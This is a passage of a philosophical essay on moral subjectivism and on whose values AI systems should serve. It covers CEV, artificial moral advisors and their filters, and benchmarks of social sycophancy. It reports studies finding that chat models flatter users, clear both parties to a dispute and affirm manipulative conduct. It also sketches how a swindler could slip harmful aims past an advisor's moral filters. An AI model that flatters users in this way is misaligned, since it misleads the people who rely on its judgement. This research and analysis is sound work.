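The blogger is right that Ana's conclusion gives her no guidance. On simple subjectivism, it means only that she disapproves of eating meat if and only if she disapproves of it. It also doesn't imply that Ben acts rightly whenever he follows his own code. Suikkanen points out that, on the version he discusses, an act I disapprove of is wrong for everyone.

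But the blogger goes too far in saying that subjectivism is compatible with any moral view. Simple subjectivism allows any moral view to be true for someone whose attitudes fit it, but each person's attitudes rule out some views for that person. Suppose Ana approves of keeping a promise to a dying friend even when breaking it would produce more happiness. If she says, as a strict utilitarian would, that keeping the promise is wrong, simple subjectivism implies that what she says is false. It also implies that she would speak falsely if she said "Some of the things I wholeheartedly approve of are wrong", which seems a modest and sensible moral opinion.

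Suikkanen also objects that if acts were wrong exactly when I disapproved of them, my disapproval would be the best evidence that an act was wrong, and hardly any other evidence would matter. Simple subjectivists had the same problem explaining why Ana should read about farms, but contextualists can largely avoid it.

His main target is expressivism, whose defenders hoped to escape these consequences. He argues that eating meat is wrong if and only if Ana can now correctly state that it is. Expressivists don't think moral facts make moral statements correct, so he thinks they must use sincerity as the standard of correctness. If disapproving of eating meat is necessary and sufficient for Ana to sincerely call it wrong, then her disapproval is also necessary and sufficient for it to be wrong. Expressivists might appeal to her idealised attitudes instead, but wrongness would then match those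 attitudes.

Suikkanen concedes that his conclusion is only that wrongness and disapproval occur together, not that one depends on the other. Simon Blackburn, a leading expressivist, denies even that they occur together. But if Suikkanen is right, expressivists can't criticise subjectivists for accepting this correlation without also criticising themselves.

### Enoch's argument from impartiality

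David Enoch argues in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011) that subjectivist views imply a duty to compromise in cases where people shouldn't compromise. Suppose Ana and Ben are spending an afternoon together, and she would rather play tennis while he would rather see a film. They should toss a coin or take turns choosing, and it would be wrong for Ana simply to insist on tennis.

Björnsson and Francén Olinder, in *Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism*, contrast this with a choice between two ways of experimenting on animals. One way avoids suffering, and the other causes serious suffering but is slightly cheaper. Suppose Ana wants the painless method because animal suffering is bad, and Ben wants the cheaper one because he thinks animal suffering is morally irrelevant. Few people who agree with Ana would want her to settle this by tossing a coin. Enoch's argument is roughly as follows:

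1. When a conflict is due only to people's preferences or similar attitudes, they ought to step back from those attitudes and find an impartial solution.
2. If moral judgements depend on attitudes, moral conflicts are also due only to people's attitudes.
3. So Ana ought to accept an impartial solution, such as a coin toss, to the conflict about the experiment.
4. But she may stand her ground.
5. So moral judgements don't depend on attitudes in that way.

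Enoch thinks moral conflicts are more like disagreements about facts. Suppose two people have to defuse a bomb. One correctly believes that they should cut the red wire, and the other wants to cut the blue wire, which would set off the bomb. The person who is right shouldn't agree to toss a coin to decide which wire to cut.

He admits that the first premise has many exceptions. Manne and Sobel give examples in *Disagreeing about How to Disagree* (2014). If you have two watches and I want both, you don't owe me one of them. If you want Brussels sprouts and I want you to eat dog food, you don't have to mix some dog food into your sprouts.

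Enoch could say that the duty to step back applies only when people need to act together. Manne and Sobel reply that this need may be what makes compromise right. Ana and Ben would each rather do either activity together than spend the afternoon apart, so it makes sense to compromise on the less important question of which to choose. The same can be true of a moral conflict. Suppose two people have to agree on how to rescue a child, and each thinks the other's method is morally slightly worse. If they can't persuade each other, they should toss a coin to pick a method and save the child.

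Enoch could instead say that every clash of preferences creates some pressure towards impartiality, though other considerations often outweigh it. But suppose I wish there were more stars in the sky and you like the sky as it is. It is hard to believe that this clash puts any pressure on me to become indifferent.

Manne and Sobel also think Enoch's comparison is unfair. In his factual disputes, one person is right and has better reasons, but neither preference in the tennis case has a similar advantage. If Ana's preference is well informed and Ben's rests on ignorance of what he really wants, there is less reason to treat the two preferences equally. Subjectivists who appeal to idealised attitudes can use this reply.

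A subjectivist can also point out that the duty to step back is itself a moral principle, so on her view it is true only relative to codes that include it. Ana's code can require her to settle disagreements about films by coin toss without requiring the same for disagreements about cruelty. Enoch would object that this exception is arbitrary unless there is an independent reason to treat moral attitudes differently from other preferences.

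Björnsson and Francén Olinder offer such a reason. They suggest that to think an act is right is to think it takes proper account of everyone's interests and preferences. If Ana insisted on tennis, she would be treating her preference as more important just because it was hers. But she insists on the painless method because she thinks it takes proper account of everyone, including the animals. They add that if moral attitudes exist to help people cooperate, we should expect these attitudes to call for fair solutions to ordinary clashes of preferences, but to give way less easily than ordinary preferences do. A contextualist can accept this explanation.

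The blogger travistalks describes a similar difference in his own attitudes. He likes a vegan pesto that his brother doesn't, but he has no desire to make other people eat it. He does want other people not to cause suffering, and factory farms bother him because of the suffering itself, not because it is objectively wrong. Ana could likewise tell Ben that she is asking him to care about what happens to the animals, not to give her feelings special weight.

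The reviewer of *Taking Morality Seriously* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Enoch's argument doesn't apply to theories that ultimately explain morality by something other than feelings or preferences. An expressivist might say, for example, that animal suffering is what makes Ana's disapproval appropriate. Individual subjectivists can't fully avoid Enoch's argument this way, because they think the suffering makes the experiment wrong only relative to codes that condemn it.

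Ben can defend himself as Ana does. He may sincerely think that the cheaper method takes proper account of everyone who matters, and that the money saved should go to patients. Enoch holds that only the person who is correct and better justified may stand their ground, as with the bomb. On individual subjectivism, Ana and Ben may each be right, relative to their own codes, to refuse a compromise. Even if neither code requires them to give way, they may still have a practical reason to compromise, since otherwise the experiment may not happen.

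## Does the view say whose values an AI should serve?

When two people have to run an experiment together, each can delay the other, but an AI system can act for Ben without Ana getting that chance. So somebody has to choose what the system will aim at. Researchers use "alignment" to mean making the system act according to chosen goals, instructions or values.

Individual subjectivism holds that moral truth is relative to each person. It does not follow that each person's AI system should serve that person's own values, or that a system that affects everybody should give everybody's values equal weight.

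### A developer, a user and a bystander

Suppose Ella's company sells an AI system that plans meals and orders the food, and Ben asks it to cater a street party. Ana lives on the same street as the party but doesn't use the system. Ella thinks a company is responsible for what it sells, so the system should follow her standards. Ben thinks a tool should do what its user considers right. Ana thinks the system should follow only values that give weight to animals' pain, whoever holds them.

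"Should" is a moral word here, so on the appraiser version the truth of each answer depends on the code of the person giving it:

| Whose values should the system serve? | By Ella's code | By Ben's code | By Ana's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's | True | False | False |
| The user's | False | True | False |
| Only those that give weight to animals' pain | False | False | True |

On this view, no answer is true independently of every person's moral code. If Ella's code required her to defer to her customers, the answer "the user's" would also be true relative to her code, but only because of what her code happens to contain.

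On the agent version, the relevant code belongs to whoever is acting. Ella builds the system, so if her code requires her to build in her own standards, she acts rightly in building them in. Ben gives the system a job, so he acts rightly in telling it to buy sausages, even if Ella has built it to refuse. Ana neither builds nor uses it, so her code doesn't count, and her interests matter only if Ella's or Ben's code gives them weight.

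The agent version would have a stranger result if the system had a moral code of its own, because the system would then act rightly whenever it followed that code. If Ella trained it to have no scruples about fraud, its frauds would be right. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, proposes crediting an AI system with its own ethics when it can derive moral principles for itself, form intentions from them and revise them when it finds inconsistencies. Lu thinks current systems fail this test, partly because language models produce moral sentences by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). That reason is doubtful, since Lu also says the test concerns what a system can do, not how it does it.

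Individual subjectivism does not imply that an AI should give everyone's values equal weight. People often infer this from the claim that no moral code is better than any other, but that claim only denies that codes can be ranked independently of anyone's attitudes. The instruction to give them equal weight is itself a moral one, and on this view no fact independent of attitudes supports it, or supports favoring one person's values over another's.

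### Premises that would close the gap

To get from individual subjectivism to an answer about AI, we have to add something. These are the likeliest candidates:

| Added premise | Answer it supports | Kind of premise |
|---|---|---|
| We should respect people's choices about their own lives | Each user's own values | Moral, so true only relative to some codes |
| Everyone has equal standing | Everyone's values, equally | Moral, so true only relative to some codes |
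| People should have a say in the rules they live under | Values that people choose democratically | Moral, so true only relative to some codes |
| Each side will get more of what it wants by bargaining than by fighting | Whatever terms the sides agree on | Practical, and true or false depending on what they want and how strong they are |

Respect for autonomy works best where a choice affects only the person making it. Ben may say that his choice to eat sausages is such a case, but Ana will say that it also affects the pig. People who care about autonomy also disagree about what respecting someone's values involves. Suppose Ana buys the system after all, and one evening she has a craving and tells it to order bacon. The system could obey her instruction, follow her moral code, do what she would want if she were calmer and better informed, or go by her past purchases, which might show that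 she regularly gives in to cravings.

The premise of equal standing does not specify who has it. It might cover only people now alive, or also people not yet born, or any creature that can suffer. Ana's and Ben's codes will differ on whom to include.

A practical version of the democratic premise is that people may trust a system more, and be less inclined to sabotage it, if they had a vote on its principles. This is a factual claim, and it gives Ella a reason to hold a vote if she wants their trust. But it doesn't imply that she would wrong anyone by refusing.

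Bargaining requires no moral truth. Suppose Ella and a rival each want to set the standards for a system that everyone will depend on. Ella values getting her way at 1, losing at 0 and a compromise at 0.6, and fighting would reduce her payoff by 0.2 whether she won or lost. If her chance of winning is *p*, she can expect *p* − 0.2 from fighting, so she does better to compromise if *p* is below 0.8. At 0.9 she does better to fight, and she no longer has a prudential reason to share control.

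Pigs and future generations can't threaten to fight, so they get nothing from such a bargain unless someone taking part in it cares about them. Harman's explanation of why people accept only a weak duty to help others also leads us to expect that the terms will favour the people whose cooperation the others need.

### Who decides who decides?

Ella, Ben and Ana might agree that they need a rule for settling these questions but disagree about which one. Ella proposes that the developer should decide, Ben that the user should, and Ana that all three should vote. If the developer chooses the rule, Ella will pick her own proposal, and if the user chooses, Ben will pick his. If they vote and each backs their own proposal, they tie. They need another rule to choose among these, and they may disagree about that one too.

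The same regress threatens any real vote on principles for AI. Somebody has to decide beforehand whether individuals or states will vote, whether a bare majority is enough, and who speaks for people who can't vote. Under individual subjectivism, every answer is true only relative to some codes. An objectivist can say that one procedure really is fair, which would end the regress. But Ella, Ben and Ana can't use that to settle anything until they agree which procedure it is.

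In practice, people stop the regress when they get tired of arguing, when somebody is strong enough to go ahead without the others, or when they happen to agree on a procedure. Only agreement gives a subjectivist a moral answer that all three can accept. If a coin toss is fair by each person's code, then "We should toss a coin" is true relative to all three codes.

### Principles that different codes could share

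Political philosophers have long looked for agreement of this kind, and people who write about AI have borrowed their methods, particularly those of John Rawls. Suppose Ana had found the true morality. Rawls thought that reasonable people who think freely will keep disagreeing about how to live, so she probably couldn't convince Ben by evidence and argument alone. If she built her morality into a powerful system anyway, she would be imposing it on him. It would be better to find fair principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs could each endorse for their own reasons. Rawls called such agreement an overlapping consensus.

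The proposal doesn't rely on subjectivism or any other metaethical theory. Whether or not objective values exist, developers can only give a system somebody's beliefs about what is valuable. An objectivist and a subjectivist could therefore support the same principles for AI while disagreeing about what makes them true.

Human rights are the usual candidate for such a consensus. One person may support a right against violence because they believe life is sacred, and another because they believe the right makes people better off. In 2019, Anna Jobin and colleagues compared 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI and found that they were converging on transparency, justice and fairness, not doing harm, responsibility, and privacy. But the guidelines interpreted these ideas differently and disagreed about whom they applied to. Companies had written the largest share, and regions such as Africa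 and Central Asia were underrepresented. Ella, Ben and Ana could all sign a statement against doing harm and still disagree as much as before about pigs.

Rawls also suggested asking what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their place in society or their own moral beliefs. They would probably want AI systems to be safe and to leave people some control over their lives. They might also oppose a large gap between those who gain from AI and those who lose. But people who can't consult their moral codes have to choose by prudence. For a subjectivist, whether they ought to keep to that choice once they learn their codes again depends on whether those codes value this sort of fairness. The choice also depends on who might be behind the veil. Ana would choose different principles if she might turn out to be a pig than if she might turn out to be Ben.

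Both methods assume that people are free and equal. This is the premise of equal standing again, so under individual subjectivism it is true only relative to moral codes that include it. Many codes do, so it is a good place to start. But we can't use it to show someone who believes in a caste system that he is mistaken by his own standards.

### Speaking of values instead of ethics

In *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) argue that it is impossible to test whether a system behaves ethically. If they are right, a developer cannot use such a test to avoid the question of whose values to use. A benchmark consists of a dataset and a way of scoring a system's performance on it. A dataset for facial recognition can record whose face is in each picture, but one for ethics would have to record which answers are morally correct.

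Researchers have tried to use moral dilemmas for this purpose. In the best known, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In another version, you can save the five only by pushing someone off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people say they would divert the trolley but wouldn't push. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, would do both. A follower of Kant would refuse to push and might also refuse to divert the trolley. LaCroix and Luccioni point out that philosophers use these cases to bring out such conflicts, so they don't have agreed answers. Anyone who marks one answer as correct is assuming that there are objective moral facts, usually without defending that assumption.

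"Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics" recommends talking about "values" instead of "ethics". It argues that values are always relative to somebody, so researchers who use the word have to ask which values a system has and whose they are. An individual subjectivist should welcome this change. If a system gave Ana's answer to 90 moral questions out of 100 and Ben's answer to 60, the subjectivist could report both scores but would have no separate score for how ethical the system was.

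An objectivist can accept the new vocabulary too, because "These are Ella's values" leaves open whether those values are any good. Ella would have to say whose values she had built in, which is better than claiming that her system is simply ethical, but she would still need a reason for choosing them.

### What people would want if they knew more

Even when we know whose values to serve, that person's present wishes may be a poor guide to those values. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but not what Yudkowsky calls his volition, since he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was.

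Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should work out humankind's volition in a similar way. It would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would then act where their extrapolated wishes agreed. A later paper with the same main title, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Tarleton 2010), presents this as an alternative to programming in a particular moral theory.

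Yudkowsky names three problems that can affect the prediction. "Spread" is unpredictability in what a person would come to want. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone would reject a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak and muddled one held by 60%. The system would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about, and if people's wishes were too chaotic, it would stop instead of guessing.

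Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives an example of the intended result. After extrapolation, nearly everyone might want to avoid being turned into paperclips but still disagree about pizza toppings. The system would act on the shared wish and not intervene in the choice of toppings.

This resembles individual subjectivism with idealised attitudes. If Ana's informed attitudes make her moral judgements true relative to her, the system would act on judgements that are true relative to nearly everyone. But subjectivism doesn't imply that a system should look for agreement among human beings. If Ben's extrapolated wishes still permitted meat and Ana's still forbade it, the system would leave the matter alone and Ben would go on eating sausages. By Ana's code, that outcome isn't neutral. The calculation doesn't include the pigs' own volition, so they count only as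 far as people would want them to.

The moral case for including all of humanity relies on everyone having equal standing. The practical case is that if the first group to build a superintelligent system could give it only their own values, every group would have a motive to build it first or to fight for control of it. A promise to include everyone makes winning the race less important. This argument can persuade people who don't believe in equality, as long as they trust the promise and aren't sure they would win.

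It is uncertain whether people's wishes would agree on much. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists the possibility that human values don't converge as one of the proposal's main problems, and reports that Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it.

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post from 2012, discusses CEV for one person. Rosati (1995) gave the name "Ideal Advisor" to theories like Brandt's and Railton's, which appeal to what a fully informed person would want. The post suggests simulating many versions of a person, starting at different times and developing along different paths. Some of these versions would then vote and make trades in a parliament.

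For Ana, the parliament might include versions of her who saw the slaughterhouse film before visiting the family farm and versions who visited the farm first. Suppose 70 out of 100 condemn all meat and 30 condemn only factory farming. Their disagreement may mean that there is no truth, relative to her, about whether it is wrong to kill the family's pigs, but the parliament can still vote to leave the pigs alone. The system can then act on the vote where Ana's idealised attitudes don't settle the question. However, whoever decides how many seats each group gets can affect the result.

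A commenter on the post distinguishes Ideal Advisor theories, which say what being good consists in, from extrapolated volition, which is a method for getting reliable advice about what to do. So an objectivist could also use the method, if she thought better informed people were more likely to discover moral truths.

### When reflection has no single result

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, has set out a range of possibilities that shows how much depends on where reflection leads. Wei Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* can be put briefly as follows:

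1. There are facts about what everyone should value, and most intelligent beings come to share those values.
2. There are such facts, but they move only part of each being's mind, so beings share some values and differ in others.
3. There are no such facts, but there are facts about the right way to turn emotions, drives and vague intuitions into consistent preferences.
4. There is no right way to do that, but each person's reflection would lead to one result, which the person can reasonably call their morality.
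5. Reflection doesn't lead to one result even for a single person. It might depend on whether you had a cup of coffee first, or on which argument you heard first.
6. There are no facts about what anyone should do, including what it would be rational to do.

The fourth alternative in the post, labelled "subjectivist", best fits individual subjectivism with idealised attitudes. If that alternative is true, a system could in principle discover Ana's values, but it wouldn't follow that the system should serve hers instead of Ben's or Ella's.

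If the fifth alternative is true, "what Ana would value on reflection" doesn't pick out a single set of values. Suppose she asks her AI system to help her think about meat, and it can start with either the film or the farm. By choosing the order, it would in effect choose her values, even if it told her nothing false. Ella could do the same by designing how the system chooses the order.

The system might instead follow Ana's present values, but these may rest on mistakes. It might act only on conclusions that every path of reflection leads to, but there may be few of them. Or it might let her decide how to reflect, but that decision may also depend on the coffee. Subjectivism doesn't say which option to prefer, unless Ana's code already includes a view about it. The sixth alternative would undermine even the practical reasons for bargaining, because there would be no fact about whether bargaining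 was rational.

### Copying people's mistakes

Objectivists have a simpler worry, that the values an AI serves may be bad. An obedient AI system in 1750, for example, would have helped John Newton run his slave ship more efficiently. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, point out that humanity includes sadists and sociopaths and that its moral record is poor. They think aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one.

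Dale and Saad focus on arguments like Street's, which start from evolution's influence on our values. They adapt an example from Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Evolution may likewise have made us favour our own group only because doing so helped our ancestors survive.

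Such arguments can also trouble people who reject objectivism. Dale and Saad give the example of a person who believes that wasting food is always wrong. Suppose that what is morally true for her is whatever she would accept after reflecting with full information, and that she would give up this belief if she knew how it had evolved. Then the belief is mistaken by her own standard, and a system that copied her present values would copy the mistake.

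So a subjectivist who appeals to idealised attitudes can share part of the objectivist's worry. If Ben cares only about human suffering, but would change his mind if he learned where that tendency came from, his AI system shouldn't treat his present attitude as a guide to his values. If learning this wouldn't change his mind, then, as with Caligula, only an objectivist can say that the system is copying an error.

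Letting a system correct people's values is also dangerous. Dale and Saad describe a system that learns to reject favouritism towards one's own species because that favouritism grew out of tribal instincts. The system might then reject the special importance of friends and family for the same reason. They also suggest that whose values a system should be aligned with depends on how much power it has. Aligning a personal assistant with your preferences may be fine if it can significantly affect only you, but a system that could shape humanity's whole future shouldn't depend on one person's whims.

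### Can metaethics wait?

Some people who think about AI safety believe we can leave these questions until later. Suppose we could build a highly intelligent system that reliably did what its user meant. Ella could tell it to do whatever is ethically best. If asked, she would say that she meant to include moral considerations she hadn't thought of, and that she didn't mean to favour her friends. The system would take this into account and could do the rest of the philosophy itself.

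That would protect Ella against many mistakes about what she wants. On contextualism, though, her own moral code determines what "ethically best" means when she says it, so Ana could give the same instruction and be asking for something different. Even if we postpone metaethics, then, we still have to choose who gives the instruction. Advocates of this approach accept that the user's ethics may differ from other people's, but they expect the difference to matter little if the user is unselfish and believes in giving everyone a say. Those are moral commitments, and somebody has to check that the user holds them before handing over control.

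Wei Dai's *Metaethics and Metaphilosophy as AI Alignment's Central Philosophical Problems* makes a different objection. He thinks people who work on alignment tend to imagine users like themselves, who know that their values may be mistaken and want to think about them carefully. Many people aren't like this, and competition for status can push their values to extremes in ways that feel to them like moral progress. His example is respect for parents in China, which he says grew more demanding until people praised someone for cutting off a piece of their own flesh to make a medicinal broth for a sick parent.

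Wei Dai argues that giving enormous power to people whose values change so easily could be as catastrophic as losing control to a misaligned AI. He also criticises those who think such power is safe because there are no objective moral truths and so nobody can be wrong about their own values. Simple subjectivists might reason this way, since on their view a person can be wrong about little except what they feel. But subjectivists who appeal to idealised attitudes think people can be wrong about their values, and even a simple subjectivist may have a moral code that condemns the results of giving people such power.

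Another participant in the discussion, who rejects objective moral truth, shares Wei Dai's concern. This person thinks there may be no single correct place for reflection to end, but that some ways of reflecting are still bad. So the practical danger doesn't depend on which metaethical theory is true. The theory matters more for what people conclude from it, and Wei Dai worries that many people are too confident in their own theories.

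Developers might also build a metaethical theory into a system. Lu warns that an overly relativist basis could make a system's behaviour unpredictable or arbitrary, while a rigid belief in universal moral truths could make it ignore local differences. The first risk depends on how developers apply relativism. A system that always followed Ana's code would be predictable, even if its developers thought that code true only relative to her. A system that adopted the code of whoever was talking to it would tell Ana that eating meat is wrong and Ben that it isn't, which a user could reasonably call arbitrary.

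Lu also considers a future in which an AI system far surpasses people in moral reasoning and reaches conclusions they find alien. Relativists could describe this as a clash between two moral outlooks, but Lu objects that they would have no criterion for deciding between the two. Individual subjectivists can each use their own moral code. Ana can judge the system's conclusions by hers and try to stop it if they appal her, but she has no criterion that the system would also have to accept. Lu doubts that believers in universal moral truths would be much better off. If there were such truths, the system would probably be better than anyone at finding them, and Ana would have to decide whether to trust a conclusion about the fate of humanity that she couldn't understand.

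## What happens when an AI tries to serve people with different values?

The design closest to individual subjectivism gives each user a system that applies that user's own moral code. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, call such a system an artificial moral advisor. The user supplies moral criteria, and the advisor gathers the relevant facts and recommends the option that best fits those criteria. Giubilini and Savulescu want such an advisor because people often fall short of their own standards. Someone who cares about the environment may still put an empty cup in the wrong bin because she doesn't know what the cup is made of or where the bin's contents will go.

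If Ana asked where to eat, her advisor would check menus and rank restaurants by how well they fit her code, which forbids meat. Ben's advisor might recommend a steakhouse on the same street. Giubilini and Savulescu mention a phone app that already did something similar for people who wanted vegan, vegetarian or humanely raised food.

Giubilini and Savulescu base the advisor on Firth's ideal observer, which was supposed to settle moral questions for everybody. Like the observer, the advisor is consistent and dispassionate, but it takes its moral starting points from the user. When it tells Ana that she ought to go to a particular restaurant, this is short for "If these are your principles, you ought to go there". An objectivist can accept that statement, just as an atheist can know what Catholic doctrine requires. So a successful advisor wouldn't be evidence for subjectivism. Giubilini and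 Savulescu themselves think ethical relativism is indefensible, and they hope their advisor would gradually lead people towards more objective moral codes.

If Ana asks whether Ben did wrong in eating sausages, an advisor that applies her criteria will say yes, which fits the appraiser version of subjectivism. To follow the agent version, it would need to know Ben's moral code. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that people could share an advisor with partners and friends. It might then remind Ana's brother that his wife is vegetarian before he books a table. That would help him be considerate, but how much his wife's values should count would still depend on his criteria.

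### How would the system learn a person's code?

Few people could write down their moral code. Giubilini and Savulescu propose that the advisor ask what the user thinks appropriate in various situations and work out a set of rules from the answers. But different rules can fit the same answers. Suppose Ana says that eating factory-farmed pork or chicken is wrong and that eating lentils is fine. She may object to eating animals, or only to causing needless suffering. To find out, the advisor would have to ask about something only one of these rules forbids, such as eating a deer killed by a car.

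The advisor can't ask Ana about every case because there are far too many. If ten yes-or-no features could affect whether an act is wrong, there would be 2^10, or 1,024, kinds of act. Without some assumption about how her verdicts are related, the advisor couldn't infer the last verdict from the other 1,023. So it has to assume that her code is fairly simple, or that it resembles other people's. Either assumption will sometimes make it conclude that her code is simpler or more ordinary than it is.

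Users could also choose a ready-made moral code. Giubilini and Savulescu imagine a Catholic expert who supplies the criteria for an advisor that helps people be good Catholics. This would suit a user whose code requires following the Church. But many Catholics reject parts of Catholic teaching, and according to individual subjectivism, that teaching has authority over them only to the extent that their own codes require following it.

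The system could also learn by watching what people do, but behaviour reflects cravings and tight budgets as well as values. Developers also train language models on preference datasets, which record which answers people preferred. This is particularly risky when users ask about their own conduct, because they may prefer an answer that excuses them to one that applies their own moral code correctly. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *ELEPHANT* that such datasets reward flattering answers.

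### Telling both sides that they are right

*ELEPHANT* is a benchmark for what its creators call social sycophancy, meaning that a model protects the user's self-image too much. One of its tests uses moral disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. Cheng and colleagues chose posts whose writers the forum had found not to be at fault, then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, retell each story from the point of view of the person at fault. This gave them 1,591 pairs. They showed each version separately to 11 models, which could answer only that the writer was or was not at fault.

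In one pair, a mother asks whether she was wrong to tell her daughter, during an argument about birth control, that she was young and stupid and knew nothing. In the other version, the daughter asks whether she was wrong to refuse her mother help afterwards. Google's Gemini blamed the mother and cleared the daughter, while GPT-4o cleared both.

The score is the share of pairs in which a model clears both writers, and it averaged 48% across the models. Cheng (2025) found a similar tendency outside paired disputes. Eleven models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when the users mentioned manipulating someone.

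We can't tell from the 48% score whether a model takes the writer's side or is slow to blame anybody. A model that tossed a coin for each story would clear both writers 25% of the time, but one that cleared 70% of writers, regardless of who had done what, would clear both 49% of the time. Models also couldn't answer that neither person was at fault, which is sometimes a reasonable view of a quarrel.

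Another problem is that many of the retold stories lose important details. Wang (2026) found this in 52% of them, as reported in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*. Using only faithful versions lowered the measured rate of moral sycophancy by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial. Wang also found that DeepSeek R1, which works through a problem before answering, had a rate of 49%, compared with 66% for DeepSeek V3.

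Most studies of this kind send questions through an API, the connection developers use to build a model into their own software. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, compared this with the ordinary chat products that the public uses. They took 1,000 of the *ELEPHANT* pairs and tested four models both ways. The share of pairs in which each model cleared both people was:

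| Model | Through the API | In the chat product |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

Klem and Peters ran each pair three times in the chat products, and the verdict was the same every time in 91% of cases, so chance explains little of the difference. They suspect that companies add instructions to make their chat products warmer, but the study wasn't designed to test this. They also suggest that DeepSeek's result may reflect the value Chinese culture places on harmony, which seems doubtful because the same company's model gave the most flattering results through the API. The results apply to the products as they were in April and May 2026, and OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model during the study.

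### Could a subjectivist defend the flattery?

A model that clears both people seems to follow the agent version of subjectivism. On that version, neither the mother nor the daughter did wrong if each lived up to her own code. Cheng and colleagues assume that a person with consistent values would support only one side. A subjectivist could reply that a model with no code of its own, which judges each person by that person's code, might consistently clear both.

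But the models didn't do that. They knew who was telling the story, but little or nothing about either person's code. Suppose Ben promises to help Ana move house and then stays in bed. Both their codes condemn breaking promises. He describes his morning to a chatbot, stresses how tired he was, and asks whether he did anything wrong. If the chatbot says no, its answer is false relative to Ben's code as well as Ana's. He may even have asked because he suspected that he had broken his own rule, and an advisor of the kind Giubilini and Savulescu describe would have told him that he had.

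A better test for a subjectivist would describe each person's moral code along with the dispute. The verdict should sometimes change if Ben's code changes and the story stays the same, but it shouldn't change if both people have the same code and only the narrator changes. *ELEPHANT* changes the narrator and leaves the codes out, so a high score shows that the models aren't applying a single standard, but a low score wouldn't show that they were applying the user's standard.

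### What is wrong with following the user?

An advisor that applied Ben's code perfectly would still ignore everyone to whom the code gives no weight. Giubilini and Savulescu consider the objection that their advisor would work as well for a psychopath as for a saint. They propose building in some basic "moral filters", which a group of moral experts might choose. The advisor might, for example, refuse to give advice about killing people or stealing. Within those limits, people could use whatever criteria they liked.

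They argue that we can justify such filters without deciding whether relativism is true, because people have to live together either way. Liberal societies already protect people's lives and require a degree of mutual respect, even from those who don't believe in either. An individual subjectivist can accept this practical argument, but it doesn't determine where the limits should be. A filter against advice on killing *people* lets Ben's advisor help him order a pig for roasting. Ana thinks the filter should cover pigs, and she could find experts who agree.

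Filters also work less well against someone who means to deceive the system. A swindler can leave "cheat pensioners" out of his stated principles, say that he wants to provide for his family, and ask which households are likely to answer the telephone during the day. A filter on moral criteria would accept the ones he gave. The advisor would have to consider what he is likely to do with the answer, and so judge him by a standard other than the one he stated.

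Fixed limits can be wrong in unusual cases. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that stealing may be right if it saves somebody from starving, but say that a user who gets no advice about this is no worse off than someone without an advisor. That is fair for a system that only advises, but if a system runs the warehouse where the food is, its refusal to release any could leave somebody to starve.

Another objection is that people would stop encountering reasons to change their minds. Giubilini and Savulescu point out that different advisors would collect different facts, depending on what their users consider morally relevant. Ana's advisor would look into how farmers treat pigs, but Ben's wouldn't, because his code doesn't make it relevant. Yet those facts, vividly presented, might change his attitudes. For a subjectivist who appeals to idealised attitudes, Ben's advisor could therefore apply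 his present code correctly and still keep him from finding out what is wrong relative to him.

The reply is that an honest advisor would often surprise its user. Someone who tells it that she wants to do as much good as possible, counting everyone equally, may hear that she should give away most of her income. She might then give more than before, settle for giving less than the advisor recommended, or decide that she doesn't accept the principle. Giubilini and Savulescu see this process as a way to reach reflective equilibrium, and they would also let the advisor suggest other values. This seems right, but it depends on the advisor telling people things they would rather not hear, and the preference datasets that Cheng and colleagues examined reward telling people what they want to hear.

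*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) notes that autonomous systems may shape people's values as well as act on them. If Ana's advisor answers thousands of her questions over ten years, it may become hard to tell whether it is following her moral code or has shaped that code through its advice.

### One dinner for the whole street

Separate AI advisors can each leave decisions to their own user, but some systems have to make one decision for several people. McKinlay and colleagues reviewed 172 papers and concluded that balancing different groups' conflicting values is part of what alignment means. Researchers often use the term "pluralistic alignment" for attempts to build systems that serve people with different values.

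Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, asks what kind of disagreement the system faces. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, one of them is wrong, and the system should treat their beliefs as evidence. If Carla wants to ski on holiday and Dan wants to snorkel, nobody is wrong, and they need a compromise. Moral disagreement is harder to classify. Suppose Emma thinks she and Fred are obliged to give their holiday money to charity, and Fred thinks they aren't. The system could treat their opinions as evidence, look for a compromise, or apply a moral theory without giving their opinions much weight.

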